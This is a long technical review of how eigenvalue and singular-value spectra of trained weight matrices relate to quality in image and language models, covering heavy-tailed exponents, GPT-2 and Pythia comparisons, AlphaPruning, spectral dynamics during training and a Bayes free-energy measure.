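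Most heads in GPT-2 are close to this random baseline. Head 6 in layer 7 is typical, while head 0 in layer 1 has a few eigenvalues far above the bulk. The largest eigenvalues are in the earliest layers, but heads within the same layer can differ widely. In a minority of heads, mostly early ones, the bulk has no clear edge and continues into a tail that looks more like a power law.

To measure how evenly a head uses its directions, the analysis computes the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is 64 if all 64 eigenvalues are equal and close to 1 if one dominates. Dividing by the number of eigenvalues gives a value between 0 and 1. Most GPT-2 heads are near the value predicted for a random matrix, while heads in larger models have lower values, so fewer directions dominate each head.

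The decline with size is probably due to training, because the shapes of the matrices alone would produce the opposite trend. For random matrices in a model with h heads, the normalised ratio is about h/(h + 2), which would rise from 0.80 in the smallest Pythia model, with eight heads, to 0.95 in the largest, with 40.

Some heads also depart from the random baseline at the low end. In GPT-2, the largest eigenvalue of a head is typically about four times the smallest, similar to the factor of about five expected for random matrices. In GPT-2 Medium and some Pythia models, this ratio reaches the millions, so the largest singular value is at least a thousand times the smallest. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* leaves open whether the weakest directions are unused, numerical errors or something learned. Comparing them with the activations, as Staats and colleagues did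 for single matrices, could help answer this.

Comparisons between model families need more care because the product doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. GPT-2 compares queries and keys directly. Pythia, Llama and Mistral first rotate at least part of each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so the plain product gives the match only for tokens at the same position. The design of the attention layer may also affect how many directions it uses. NYU Tandon's *Random matrix analysis reveals capacity bottlenecks in transformer multi-head attention* reports that a normalised measure of rank collapses after five layers with standard attention but stays above 60 per cent throughout with one compressed variant.

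Newer models show little sign of power laws in these products. *Spectral Taxonomy of QK Circuits in Transformer Models* covers the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families, up to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. It rescales each head's eigenvalues to the same mean, sorts the heads into six groups by spectral shape, and fits a gamma distribution to each group's average spectrum. The fits are close, and a gamma distribution has an exponential tail, so by the usual definition these average spectra are not heavy-tailed. (The post calls some layers "power-law like", but the formula it gives for them is an exponential.) Averages over many heads can still hide a few with much heavier tails, and the early GPT-2 heads suggest that such heads exist.

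## How the exponents vary with model size and family, and whether they track quality

Heavy-tailed self-regularization theory predicts that heavier tails go with better models. *SETOL* (2025), which develops the theory further, limits this claim to exponents between about 2 and 6 and treats α = 2 as a critical boundary. If a power law with α below 2 continued without limit, even its mean would be infinite. (The paper names the variance instead, but the variance is already infinite for any α below 3.)

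In language models, exponents can help distinguish a badly trained model from a well-trained one of the same design. They are much less useful for ranking good models. Model size or the amount of training could explain several of the published correlations between exponents and quality.

### GPT and GPT-2 small

OpenAI's first GPT (2018) and the smallest GPT-2 (2019) have the same number of layers, and their matrices have the same shapes apart from the embeddings. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a larger and better data set, so comparing the two models is a fairly good test of whether exponents reflect the quality of training.

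Martin and colleagues found clearly larger exponents in GPT than in GPT-2 small. In GPT, one group of exponents stays near 4 throughout the network, while another rises with depth and reaches 12. GPT-2 small has the same two groups, but one stays near 3.5 and the other rises only slightly, to no more than 6. Aspect-ratio bias cannot explain the difference, because the two models have matrices of the same shapes. Exponents as high as 12 are imprecise, but the tail in those layers is clearly lighter in GPT than in GPT-2 small.

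GPT has smaller weight norms than the better-trained GPT-2 small, although researchers usually take smaller norms as a sign that a network will do better on new data. The largest eigenvalue in each layer, λmax, is typically about 50 in GPT and about 350 in GPT-2 small. Martin and colleagues use the term "scale collapse" for the unusually small weights in some of GPT's layers. Weighted alpha also ranks the two models in the wrong order, because it multiplies each exponent by the logarithm of λmax. It is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2 small, although lower should be better.

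This is why Martin and colleagues prefer the plain average of α for spotting poorly trained models. But the comparison involves only one pair of models, and they differ in more than their data. GPT-2 also normalises its token vectors at a different point in each layer, which could affect the size of the weights and perhaps the shape of the spectrum.

### Model size in the GPT-2 series

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. Martin and colleagues treat the larger versions as better and say they were also trained on more data. The table gives averages over each model's layers, excluding the embeddings. The last column is weighted alpha divided by the average log λmax, which gives an average exponent weighted toward layers with a larger log λmax.

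| Model | Log Frobenius norm | Log λmax | Weighted alpha | Weighted alpha ÷ log λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.64 | 1.72 | 7.01 | 4.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.04 | 2.54 | 9.62 | 3.79 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.08 | 2.58 | 9.74 | 3.78 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.85 | 1.99 | 7.67 | 3.85 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.86 | 1.92 | 7.17 | 3.73 |

Weighted alpha falls by 26 per cent from Medium to XL, as the theory predicts, but almost all of this improvement comes from the size of the weights. Log λmax also falls by 26 per cent, while the exponent in the last column falls by only about 1 per cent. Weighted alpha and log λmax rank the four GPT-2 models identically, and both put one of the six pairs, small and Medium, in the wrong order.

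The plain average of α barely changes with size, at 3.82 for Medium, 3.97 for Large and 3.81 for XL. Martin and colleagues describe this as a decrease with increasing size, but Large has the highest value of the three. They also found more unusually large exponents in the larger models, which they had not expected. They suggest that these models had too little data for their size, which left some layers undertrained. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both smaller exponents in a larger model (if it is better) and larger ones (if it is undertrained) would then fit the theory.

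Meta's first LLaMA models, a later family, follow the expected trend more closely. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found in *AlphaPruning* that the average exponent falls as these models grow from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The matrices have nearly the same proportions at every size, so aspect-ratio bias is unlikely to explain this. However, Meta trained the two largest models on about 40 per cent more text than the two smallest, so the trend could reflect data as well as size.

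### Test error and the train-test gap

Researchers need to decide what the exponents should predict before testing them more widely. Much earlier work on image networks tried to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's test and training errors. This works well enough for a network that classifies every training image correctly, because its training error is zero, so the gap equals the test error.

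Language models do not reach zero training error, so the gap between training and test error can rank them differently from test error itself. Suppose model A has a training error of 10 per cent and a test error of 18 per cent, while model B has 25 and 28 per cent. B has the smaller gap, 3 points against 8, but A makes fewer errors on new text. A measure that ranks gaps perfectly would rank the worse model first. Knowing both training errors as well as this ranking would not be enough to identify the better model, because that also depends on the sizes of the gaps.

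Yang and colleagues compared 28 measures on transformers that translate German into English. These models never came close to fitting their training data perfectly, since they scored some other token above the correct one for at least a tenth of the tokens throughout training. The norms of the weights predicted the gap between training and test performance well, but often ranked the models in the opposite order of translation quality.

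### Translation models with different data and training

Yang and colleagues trained 360 of these translation models. They varied the number of sentence pairs from 160,000 to 2.56 million, the learning rate over eight values, the width of the token vectors from 256 to 1,024, and the number of layers from four to eight. They measured quality with the BLEU score, which compares a model's translations with human ones. They also used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

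One analysis varied a single setting at a time. Measures based on the fitted tail did particularly well when only the amount of data or the learning rate varied, and several reached rank correlations close to 1 when it was the amount of data. Norms did much worse, but dividing them by the square root of the number of training examples brought them to a similar level. Tail measures do not need this correction, which is an advantage when the amount of training data is unknown.

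Models with different numbers of layers had nearly the same BLEU score, so comparing them was not a useful test of whether a measure tracks quality.

A second analysis followed each model during training. The best measure, by median rank correlation with BLEU, was the decay rate of a fitted exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail. The rate c of the exponential factor in the truncated power law came second. So a measure can track quality without being based on a power law.

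Yang and colleagues class both rates as measures of shape, but the rates also depend on scale. Doubling every weight cuts both rates to a quarter, so a falling rate could reflect only growing weights. This would also explain why norms have the opposite correlation with BLEU. A smaller rate and a smaller norm are both supposed to indicate a better model, but larger weights lower the rate and raise the norm. If the better models have larger weights, the rates will correlate with BLEU in the expected direction and the norms in the opposite one. The result for α is more informative because α does not change with scale.

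Truncated power laws are more useful than plain ones for poorly trained models. When α exceeds about 4, the spectrum often has no straight section on a log-log plot, so a plain power law fits badly or covers only a small part of it. A truncated power law can still fit closely over a wider range.

Models trained on more data may have heavier tails because they received more weight updates, rather than because of the data itself. Yang and colleagues trained every model for 20 passes through its data, so at the same batch size a model with 2.56 million sentence pairs received 16 times as many updates as one with 160,000. Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment with image networks had the same problem.

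### Trends that reverse within a group

The expected relation between α and quality can reverse depending on which models an analyst compares. Yang and colleagues estimated the best combination of learning rate and depth for each of five amounts of data. Heavier tails went with higher BLEU scores across these optimal settings, but could go with worse translations among models with poorly chosen settings.

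Adding models trained with very high learning rates, 1.5 and 2 times the standard schedule, produced a Simpson's paradox. Heavier tails still tended to go with better translations within the groups, but with worse translations across all the models. The models with high learning rates had low BLEU scores and dominated the overall trend.

Yang and colleagues respond that the theory applies to well-trained models, so analysts should keep poorly trained ones from biasing the results. This is reasonable for choosing among models already known to be good. But someone who has only the weights may not know which models are well trained, and finding out is one of the main uses proposed for α. The response also conflicts with the GPT comparison, where the exponent was useful because one model was poorly trained.

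*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help* (2026) reports a case in which the exponents did not track quality. It compares ordinary transformers, which use layer normalisation to rescale each token's vector, with versions that instead use a function that keeps the values within bounds. In one test, with 118 million training tokens, 92.2 per cent of the modified model's layers had an exponent below 6, against 63.6 per cent of the ordinary model's, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9 per cent higher. These are small experiments, and a defender of the theory could say that neither model had enough data. They still show that a change of architecture can make the tails look healthier while making the model worse.

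### Rankings of finished models

Yang and colleagues also tested 51 finished language models from about 2018 to 2020, including versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Google's T5. They compared models within eight series, treating larger models as better. On average, the tail measures again ranked the models better than norms did, but the researchers acknowledge that none of the rank correlations was particularly strong. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* cites the same group when it calls the exponents "strongly predictive of model performance", which overstates this part of the evidence.

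The 51 models include 24 small versions of BERT that help explain the weak correlations. They combine four widths, from 128 to 768, with six depths, from two to 12 layers. The truncated power law's rate c correctly ranked wider models as better but wrongly ranked shallower models as better. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the spectrum and the truncated fit ranked both width and depth correctly. A series in which width and depth increase together can hide an error like c's depth ranking, because the two effects partly cancel.

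In the eight series, measures from the plain power law tracked quality better than those from the truncated one, whereas the reverse was true for many of the translation models. Yang and colleagues suggest that a plain power law described the finished models more naturally because they had much more training. The comparison does not establish this, because they searched for the best cut-off for the plain power law but fixed it at the peak of the spectrum for the truncated one. A measure can also rank models well without coming from the best description of their spectra.

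The stable rank tracked quality poorly when width varied, both in the translation models and in the finished ones. This is mostly because a lower stable rank is supposed to indicate a better model, but wider models start with a higher one. For a square matrix of pure noise, the stable rank is about a quarter of the width, so widening a model from 256 to 1,024 dimensions raises it from 64 to 256 before any training. It is safer to compare stable ranks between matrices of the same size.

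The exponent α cannot replace a measure of concentration such as the stable rank, because it depends on the fitted range and a single large outlier barely changes it. For similar reasons, *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) uses the exponent only as a rough guide for choosing layers, and measures concentration with the participation ratio, computed from the whole spectrum.

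### Exponents through the layers of Llama models

Lu and colleagues averaged the exponents within each transformer block of LLaMA-7B and found heavier tails in the early blocks than in the later ones, a consistent pattern that is lost in an average over the whole model. The stable rank follows the same pattern, with lower values near the input. The exponents also tend to rise towards the end of image networks such as VGG and ResNet, except in VGG's fully connected layers.

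Lu and colleagues conclude that the early blocks are better trained. Users of WeightWatcher make similar judgements about individual layers, and Calculation Consulting's *Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposes using exponents to find "bad" layers in Llama and Falcon. But early and late blocks have different functions, so their best weights might have different spectra. A difference in exponents between two blocks is therefore weaker evidence about training than a difference between the same block in two versions of a model.

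AlphaPruning uses the exponents to set how much of each block to prune. The share of weights it removes from a block rises linearly with the block's average exponent, and a scaling factor then brings the total removed to the chosen level.

Lu and colleagues tested this rule with several spectral measures in place of α. They removed 70 per cent of LLaMA-7B's weights, using the pruning method Wanda to choose which weights to remove within each matrix, based on the size of each weight and the size of the inputs it multiplies. Before pruning, the model had a perplexity of 5.68 on Wikipedia text.

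| Measure used to divide the pruning among blocks | Perplexity after pruning |
|---|---|
| None (the same share everywhere) | 85.77 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 246.84 |
| Frobenius norm | 59.82 |
| Stable rank | 41.24 |
| Weighted alpha | 27.60 |
| α | 23.86 |

The exponent was also the best of these measures with two other pruning methods. Average accuracy on seven language tasks was 36.73 per cent with equal pruning, 44.42 per cent with AlphaPruning and 60.08 per cent without pruning.

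AlphaPruning's gain is much smaller over OWL, a stronger earlier method that divides the pruning according to unusually large activations. OWL reached a perplexity of 24.57 in the same test. AlphaPruning still beat OWL in 20 of 21 combinations of model and pruning method at this level of pruning. Its advantage grows when more weights are removed, and at 80 per cent its perplexity on LLaMA-7B was about 304 points lower than OWL's.

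Brief fine-tuning removes most of AlphaPruning's advantage over equal pruning. When the pruning method SparseGPT removed 70 per cent of the weights, perplexity was 18.54 with AlphaPruning and 26.30 with equal pruning. After fine-tuning, the figures were 10.95 and 11.21.

### Whether a low exponent marks an important layer

AlphaPruning's success seems to support the idea that heavy-tailed layers contain more of what the model has learned. But Lu and colleagues found the opposite rule for low-rank approximation, which compresses a matrix by deleting its smallest singular values. LLaMA-7B performed better when they compressed the heavy-tailed layers more.

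The two results are compatible. In a heavy-tailed matrix, a few large singular values make up much of the total, so deleting the small ones changes the matrix little. Setting individual weights to zero changes the whole spectrum, including the large singular values. The exponent can therefore help predict how a layer responds to one kind of damage, but it is not a general measure of the layer's importance.

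A similar reversal occurs between whole networks and single layers. Barsbey and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks with heavier tails are easier to compress. Lu and colleagues reproduced this with four trained networks, but found that within each network the heavy-tailed layers were harder to prune.

AlphaPruning may help simply because it removes fewer weights from early blocks, which could be more sensitive to pruning for reasons unrelated to their tails. A rule based only on depth would be a useful control, and might do nearly as well on LLaMA-7B. AlphaPruning also works on vision transformers and on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. OWL does much worse on these models because they lack the unusually large activations it depends on.

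### Families and newer open models

In the most recent large survey, Zhang and colleagues describe each model by a profile that contains the exponent of every weight matrix. To compare two models, they rank each model's layers by exponent separately for each of seven matrix types, then average the rank correlations between the models. The result is 1 if the layers rank in the same order in both models for every matrix type.

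Comparing these profiles identified the correct base for 126 of 128 models derived from eight base models (98.44 per cent). Unrelated families can still have similar profiles. Llama 2's profile has a similarity of 0.92 with that of the first LLaMA, 0.77 with Mistral-7B and 0.66 with Llama 3.1. The feed-forward matrices separate independently trained models better than the attention matrices do.

The method also works on some models from 2025. Pangu Pro MoE, a Huawei model that sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward networks, has a similarity of 0.91 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B but only 0.04 with Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter version. Three reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning have similarities of 0.99 with the models they came from, even though this training can greatly improve a model's reasoning. A profile is therefore a better guide to a model's origin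 than to its abilities.

Zhang and colleagues also used the profiles to predict benchmark scores for 499 open models, basing each prediction on the three most similar models with known scores. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average error was 1.95 points, compared with 3.14 points for a method that uses the models' activations. The activation method was more accurate on two of the other three benchmarks.

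These predictions do not test whether a lower α means a better model. Adding 1 to every exponent in a model would not change the order of its layers, so its profile similarity would stay the same. The method probably works largely because the nearest neighbours are versions of the same base model, which tend to have similar scores. When the researchers added random noise as large as the weights to Llama 2, which should seriously damage the model, its similarity with the original was still about 0.98. The exponents generally rose, as the theory would predict, but profile similarity does not capture most of that change.

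A harder test used fine-tuned models that scored at least five points higher than their base models. Across two Llama families and four benchmarks, the predicted and actual rankings agreed significantly in every case except MMLU for Llama 2. The profiles therefore seem to contain some information beyond the name of the base model. That information may still be about origin, because models with the same kind of fine-tuning have similar profiles and probably similar scores.

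No published study seems to rank the leading open-weight models of 2026 by average exponent. The direct evidence that lower exponents mean better language models still comes mainly from older models such as GPT-2 and BERT.

### Comparison with image networks

No single measure ranks models best in both fields. The table compares the image classifiers discussed earlier with the language models above.

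| Measure | Image networks | Language models | Could size explain the ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average α | Less useful than weighted alpha for ranking good models in a series | Separates GPT from GPT-2 small, but puts GPT-2 Large behind Medium | Not for GPT and GPT-2 small, which have the same matrix shapes |
| Largest eigenvalue | As good as weighted alpha in VGG and DenseNet, but weaker in ResNet-1K | Wrong for GPT and GPT-2 small; one of six GPT-2 pairs wrong | Yes, in series where larger models are better |
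| Weighted alpha | Best in ResNet-1K | Makes the same ranking errors as the largest eigenvalue | Yes, for the same reason |
| Stable rank | Not part of the comparison | Poor when width varies | Yes, because it increases with width even in random matrices |

Size is a particular problem for the finished language models because Yang and colleagues treated the larger models in each series as better, so parameter count would rank every series perfectly by definition. The image studies at least compared the measures with published test accuracies, although depth alone could have ranked several of the series nearly as well.

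The translation models provide the better test, because Yang and colleagues held width and depth fixed while changing the data. None of the image series that Martin and colleagues compared had this control. Ruling out the effect of extra updates as well would require training models of the same size for the same number of steps and varying only the quality of the text.

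## How spectra change during training in image and language models

Finished models differ in size, data and length of training, which makes their exponents hard to interpret. Comparing copies of one network saved during training holds size and data fixed, and shows whether its spectrum takes its final shape early or keeps changing until the end.

### Four kinds of network under one protocol

*Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) tracks singular values and singular vectors in four kinds of network, with three training runs of each.

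| Network | Task | Data | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | Classifying images | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum |
| UNet (mostly convolutional) | Generating images of digits | MNIST | AdamW |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence network) | Recognising speech | LibriSpeech | AdamW |
| Transformer with 12 layers | Predicting text | Wikitext-103 | AdamW |

They summarised each spectrum by its effective rank, which is roughly the number of singular values that matter. If p₁, p₂, … are the singular values divided by their sum, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four equal singular values have an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 have one of 3.6, which drops to 2.2 if the largest grows from 2 to 8. (The formula that Yunis and colleagues print lacks the exponential. Within one matrix this makes no difference to whether the rank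 rises or falls, but it distorts comparisons between matrices of different sizes.)

In all four networks, which process images, speech or text, the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training because the largest singular values grew much faster than the rest. The singular vectors with the largest singular values were also the first to settle into their final directions. In VGG-16 both measures changed abruptly about halfway through, probably because the training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold.

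Deleting the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix outside the final layer left all four networks close to their full performance. Staats and colleagues compared tenths of the singular values in Pythia's feed-forward matrices and found that the smallest tenth mattered more than middle tenths. The two results are compatible if removing the smallest tenth does more damage than removing a middle tenth but still does little damage overall.

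Theories of networks without nonlinear functions often assume that neighbouring layers are aligned, meaning the strongest output direction of one layer is also the strongest input direction of the next. Yunis and colleagues found only weak alignment in the four networks. This alignment appeared soon after training began and then became more diffuse. The transformer's query and key matrices were more aligned than most pairs, which makes sense because no nonlinear function separates them.

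### Weight decay and the data

Stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank in all four networks. On its own, weight decay would shrink every singular value by the same factor and leave the effective rank unchanged. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the rank falls because training preserves the large singular values, which the network needs to perform well, while the small ones decay.

The clearest difference between the networks was that, at high levels of weight decay, the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers became closely aligned in the transformer but not in the other three. This may not be due to the type of data, because the networks also differ in architecture and their levels of weight decay are not comparable. At the highest settings, weight decay alone would shrink the transformer's weights by about 0.6 per cent per step at its peak learning rate, and VGG-16's by about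 10 per cent per step once momentum has built up. This would explain why VGG-16's weights collapsed towards zero sooner.

The fall in rank also depends on whether the labels match the images. In a separate experiment, the group trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or random ones. The network fitted the training images perfectly both times, but its inner layers had a much lower effective rank with the true labels. Neighbouring layers also stayed aligned with each other when the labels were true, whereas with random labels this alignment appeared and then vanished.

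A small transformer that learned modular addition showed a similar connection between rank and generalisation. Trained on 30 per cent of the possible sums with strong weight decay, it first memorised its examples and much later learned to solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The effective rank of all its matrices dropped at the same time as its error on new sums. Trained on 90 per cent of the sums, it generalised without weight decay. Its singular values were much larger than in the first case, but its effective rank was still low. In this task, rank was a better guide to generalisation than the size of the weights.

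Yunis and colleagues also studied when two trained copies of a network can be averaged without loss of performance. Copies that branched from a shared checkpoint after a little training could be averaged, and they had similar top singular vectors. Copies from different random starts had neither property. Adding enough random noise to the weights partway through training removed both properties at once in all four networks. The noise might have disrupted each property independently, so this doesn't prove that shared singular vectors make averaging work. The largest model in these experiments was the 12-layer transformer, and larger ones may behave differently.

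### A shape that settles early in language models

In *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared each matrix's singular values during training with those at the end. They used cosine similarity, which ignores overall size and equals 1 when two spectra have the same shape. In GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million parameters and Llama-type models with 0.5 and 2 billion, the similarity came close to 1 early in training, while the weights themselves were still far from their final values.

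They also divided the singular values by their sum and measured how much this normalised list changed at each step. In the smaller GPT-2 model, the change peaked at about 0.01 during the first 1,000 steps, while the loss fell from about 10 to about 4. The change then dropped to about 0.0001, and the loss improved only slowly. In the other three models, the spectrum also changed most while the loss was falling quickly. The tail exponent in small translation models also fell quickly and then stabilised, and Conjecture found that Pythia's feed-forward spectra changed little after step 1,000.

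A change of 0.0001 per step is small but not negligible. For a random 768×768 matrix, the normalised list is a vector of length 0.043, so each step moves it by about 0.2 per cent of its length. Ten thousand steps in random directions would move it by roughly a quarter of its length. The high cosine similarity suggests that most of the steps cancel out, but a slow drift is still possible.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute the early settling to the growth of the weights. An update of a given size changes a matrix's shape less when the matrix has a larger norm. The change per step is therefore at most a constant multiple of η/‖W‖, where η is the learning rate and ‖W‖ is the norm of the matrix. They prove this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, assuming that its weights start small and keep growing. Under further assumptions, they also prove that once the shape has settled,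 the change in shape limits how much the loss can fall in one step.

Their experiments with different training methods make it doubtful that the settled shape is what slows learning:

- **Learning rate:** When they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten, the spectrum changed less at each step, but the loss started falling again.
- **Weight decay:** In the 0.5-billion-parameter Llama-type model, weight decay made the changes larger. The loss was similar to that without weight decay for 60,000 of the 80,000 steps, then became lower.
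- **Optimiser:** Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each update, reached a lower loss than Adam with changes about a tenth as large.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues accept that the size of the change does not measure performance. The loss and the spectrum both change quickly at first, probably because early updates are large relative to the weights. That explanation is not specific to text, and the group did not test image networks, so spectra might settle early just as often there.

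### A free energy computed from the weights

In *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that image and language models train differently. Their argument starts from a measure of quality called the Bayes free energy.

The earlier layers of a network turn each input into a list of features, and the final weight matrix W turns those features into m outputs. Good features should let many different final matrices produce the right answers. The marginal likelihood measures this by averaging the fit to the training data over random final matrices. The free energy is the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so lower is better.

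Computing it normally requires the features of every training example. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the network fits its training data exactly, and that W is the smallest matrix that does so. The features can then be expressed through W and the correct answers. After dropping terms that are the same for all models trained on the same data, they obtain

F = (λ/2m) Tr WᵀW − (1/2m) log det WᵀW + ½ log(2π/λ).

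The first term penalises large weights, because the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. The second penalises eigenvalues close to zero, because the determinant is their product. λ sets the balance between the two and reflects a prior expectation of how small the final weights will be.

Let A be the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G their geometric mean. The formula becomes

F = ½(λA − log G + log(2π/λ)),

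which is lowest when λ = 1/A. At that value,

F = ½(1 + log 2π) + ½ log(A/G).

At the best λ, the free energy therefore depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. This ratio is at least 1, and equals 1 only when all eigenvalues are equal. For the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0.25, the arithmetic mean is 1.5625 and the geometric mean is 1, so the ratio is 1.56. Replacing the smallest eigenvalue with 0.0025 raises the ratio to 4.7 even though the upper tail is unchanged, so the free energy measures how uneven the whole spectrum is, not how heavy its tail is.

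### The High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution

To connect the free energy with heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues model trained spectra with the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* had proposed for trained weights.

The eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to repel each other. In the formula for their joint probability, this repulsion appears as a factor |uᵢ − uⱼ|ᵇ for every pair of eigenvalues, with b = 1 for an ordinary matrix of real Gaussian numbers. If b shrinks as the number of eigenvalues N grows, so that κ = bN stays finite, the eigenvalues spread out more widely than the Marchenko-Pastur law allows. Their limiting distribution is then the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur distribution, which becomes the ordinary law as κ goes to infinity.

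A second parameter, β, sets the scale. If γ is the shorter side of the matrix divided by the longer, the density for large eigenvalues x is proportional to

x^(κ/2γ + κ/2 − 1) e^(−βx),

and the mean eigenvalue is κ/(2γβ). Wilson and colleagues call the ratio h = κ/β the scale-based heaviness. But h is just 2γ times the mean eigenvalue, so it measures the size of the weights rather than the shape of the tail. In practice they also shift the whole distribution upwards by the smallest eigenvalue, τ.

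This distribution does not have a heavy tail by the usual definition because it includes an exponential factor. Its power-law factor is never steeper than 1/x, so any faster decline in the tail comes from the exponential. For some matrices, the group removed the five largest and five smallest eigenvalues before fitting, which could hide a few strong outliers. They also note that the distribution doesn't cover the bulk+spikes phase of older networks.

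Taken literally, the weakened repulsion would also make very small gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues common, unless κ is comparable to N. Thamm and colleagues found no such excess of small gaps in trained image networks, so the distribution is probably better understood as a flexible curve that describes the overall shape of a spectrum.

### The contrast between ResNet50 and Pythia

Wilson and colleagues trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. The network reached 99 per cent accuracy on the training images by about epoch 25, so most of the training came after it had almost perfectly fitted the data. For CIFAR-100, they analysed the final layer. For CIFAR-10, the final layer was too small because there are only ten classes, so they used a flattened convolution from the third layer.

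For Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B, the analysis used copies of each model saved during training and examined the final matrix, which turns a token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Test error was measured on LAMBADA, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage.

| | ResNet50 | Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Nearly fixed | Keeps rising |
| h | Falls | Close to its predicted best value from early on |
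| When test error is lowest | When h is near its predicted best value | When κ is high |
| Reported correlations between free energy and test error | 0.927 and 0.984 | 0.986 and 0.965 |

Smaller ResNets and two other Pythia models gave similar results. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network may have inherently different learning dynamics.

In ResNet50, κ hardly changes during training and τ is roughly proportional to 1/β, so the whole spectrum shrinks but keeps its shape. In Pythia, the mean eigenvalue stays roughly constant while the shape changes. Weight decay could account for much of the shrinking in ResNet50. With the group's settings, weight decay acting alone at a constant learning rate would reduce the weights by about 1 per cent per epoch, leaving them at less than a fifth of their original size after 175 epochs.

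The two models also differ in how they were trained. ResNet50 was trained for 200 passes over a small data set, while Pythia was trained for only about one pass over its text and never came close to fitting it exactly. The derivation assumes an exact fit and a squared-error loss, neither of which applies to Pythia. Training an image network for one pass over a very large data set would be a fairer comparison, and might also produce a rising κ.

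### How much of the ResNet50 result is built in

For each training run, Wilson and colleagues set λ to 1/A*, where A* is the mean eigenvalue at the epoch with the lowest test error, and kept it fixed for the rest of the run. This choice of λ largely determines the result.

If the spectrum keeps its shape, A and G change in proportion, and the free energy is

F = ½(A/A* − log(A/A*)) + constant.

This is smallest at A = A*, the mean eigenvalue at the best epoch. The predicted best h follows from the same λ, so it matches the observed h at that epoch if the fitted distribution has the right mean. Therefore, the finding that test error is lowest when h reaches its best value is not an independent prediction.

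The correlations of 0.927 and 0.984 also depend on the rest of the curve, but they are less impressive than they look, because replacing the mean eigenvalue with the epoch number would also give a curve with its minimum at the best epoch. When Wilson and colleagues reset λ at every epoch, so that only the shape of the spectrum mattered, the correlation in image networks became very poor. They acknowledge that choosing λ afterwards is a limitation, and that h can't be used to decide when to stop training without a way to choose λ in advance.

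They also trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels, so that there was nothing useful to learn. The distribution still fitted the weights very well, and free energy had a correlation of 0.819 with test error. They take this as further support for the theory. The correlation could also come from the size of the weights, because test error was measured as cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, and smaller weights can make a network less confident. Since the distribution fitted even these weights, a good fit evidently doesn't prove that a network has learned anything general.

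The Pythia result does not have the same problem, because the correlation remains when λ is reset at every checkpoint. However, test error falls for most of training while κ rises, and any quantity that changes steadily, probably including the number of training steps, would correlate strongly with test error.

The results for other layers are mixed. In ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, free energy has a correlation above 0.9 with test error in every layer, again with λ set afterwards. In Pythia, it tracks test error well in the matrices labelled "Dense" (probably the attention-output matrices, which have that name in Pythia's code). It tracks test error less consistently in the query-key matrices, and in most layers of Pythia-12B their free energy rises as the model improves.

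### Comparing different models

Free energy can also rank finished models. For this, Wilson and colleagues set λ for each model from its own weights. They used image classifiers from the torchvision library, six Pythia models and six models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family.

For torchvision models, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71, excluding vision transformers and networks that use dropout (randomly switching off features during training) just before the final layer. The table adds those groups and older versions of the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models that Martin and colleagues had studied. All three measures should have negative correlations if they work as intended.

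| Image models | Free energy | Weighted alpha | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout or vision transformers | −0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| With dropout before the final layer | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Older ResNet, VGG and DenseNet models | 0.48 | −0.87 | 0.54 |

No measure works in every group. Free energy does best in the first group but fails for vision transformers. Wilson and colleagues suggest that splitting these networks into features and a final layer is too crude, but it is unclear why the same split would work for language transformers, which have a similar structure. The failure is also not uniform, since the correlation is −0.83 among the Swin models, one of the two vision-transformer families tested.

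Weighted alpha ranks the older models well, but its correlation has the wrong sign in the first group. Among ResNets, the correlation weakens from −1.00 with the older weights to −0.20 with the current ones, which torchvision optimised more carefully for accuracy, so the measure seems to depend on how the networks were trained. The correlation for α has the wrong sign in three of the four groups, so a heavier tail does not generally indicate a better image model.

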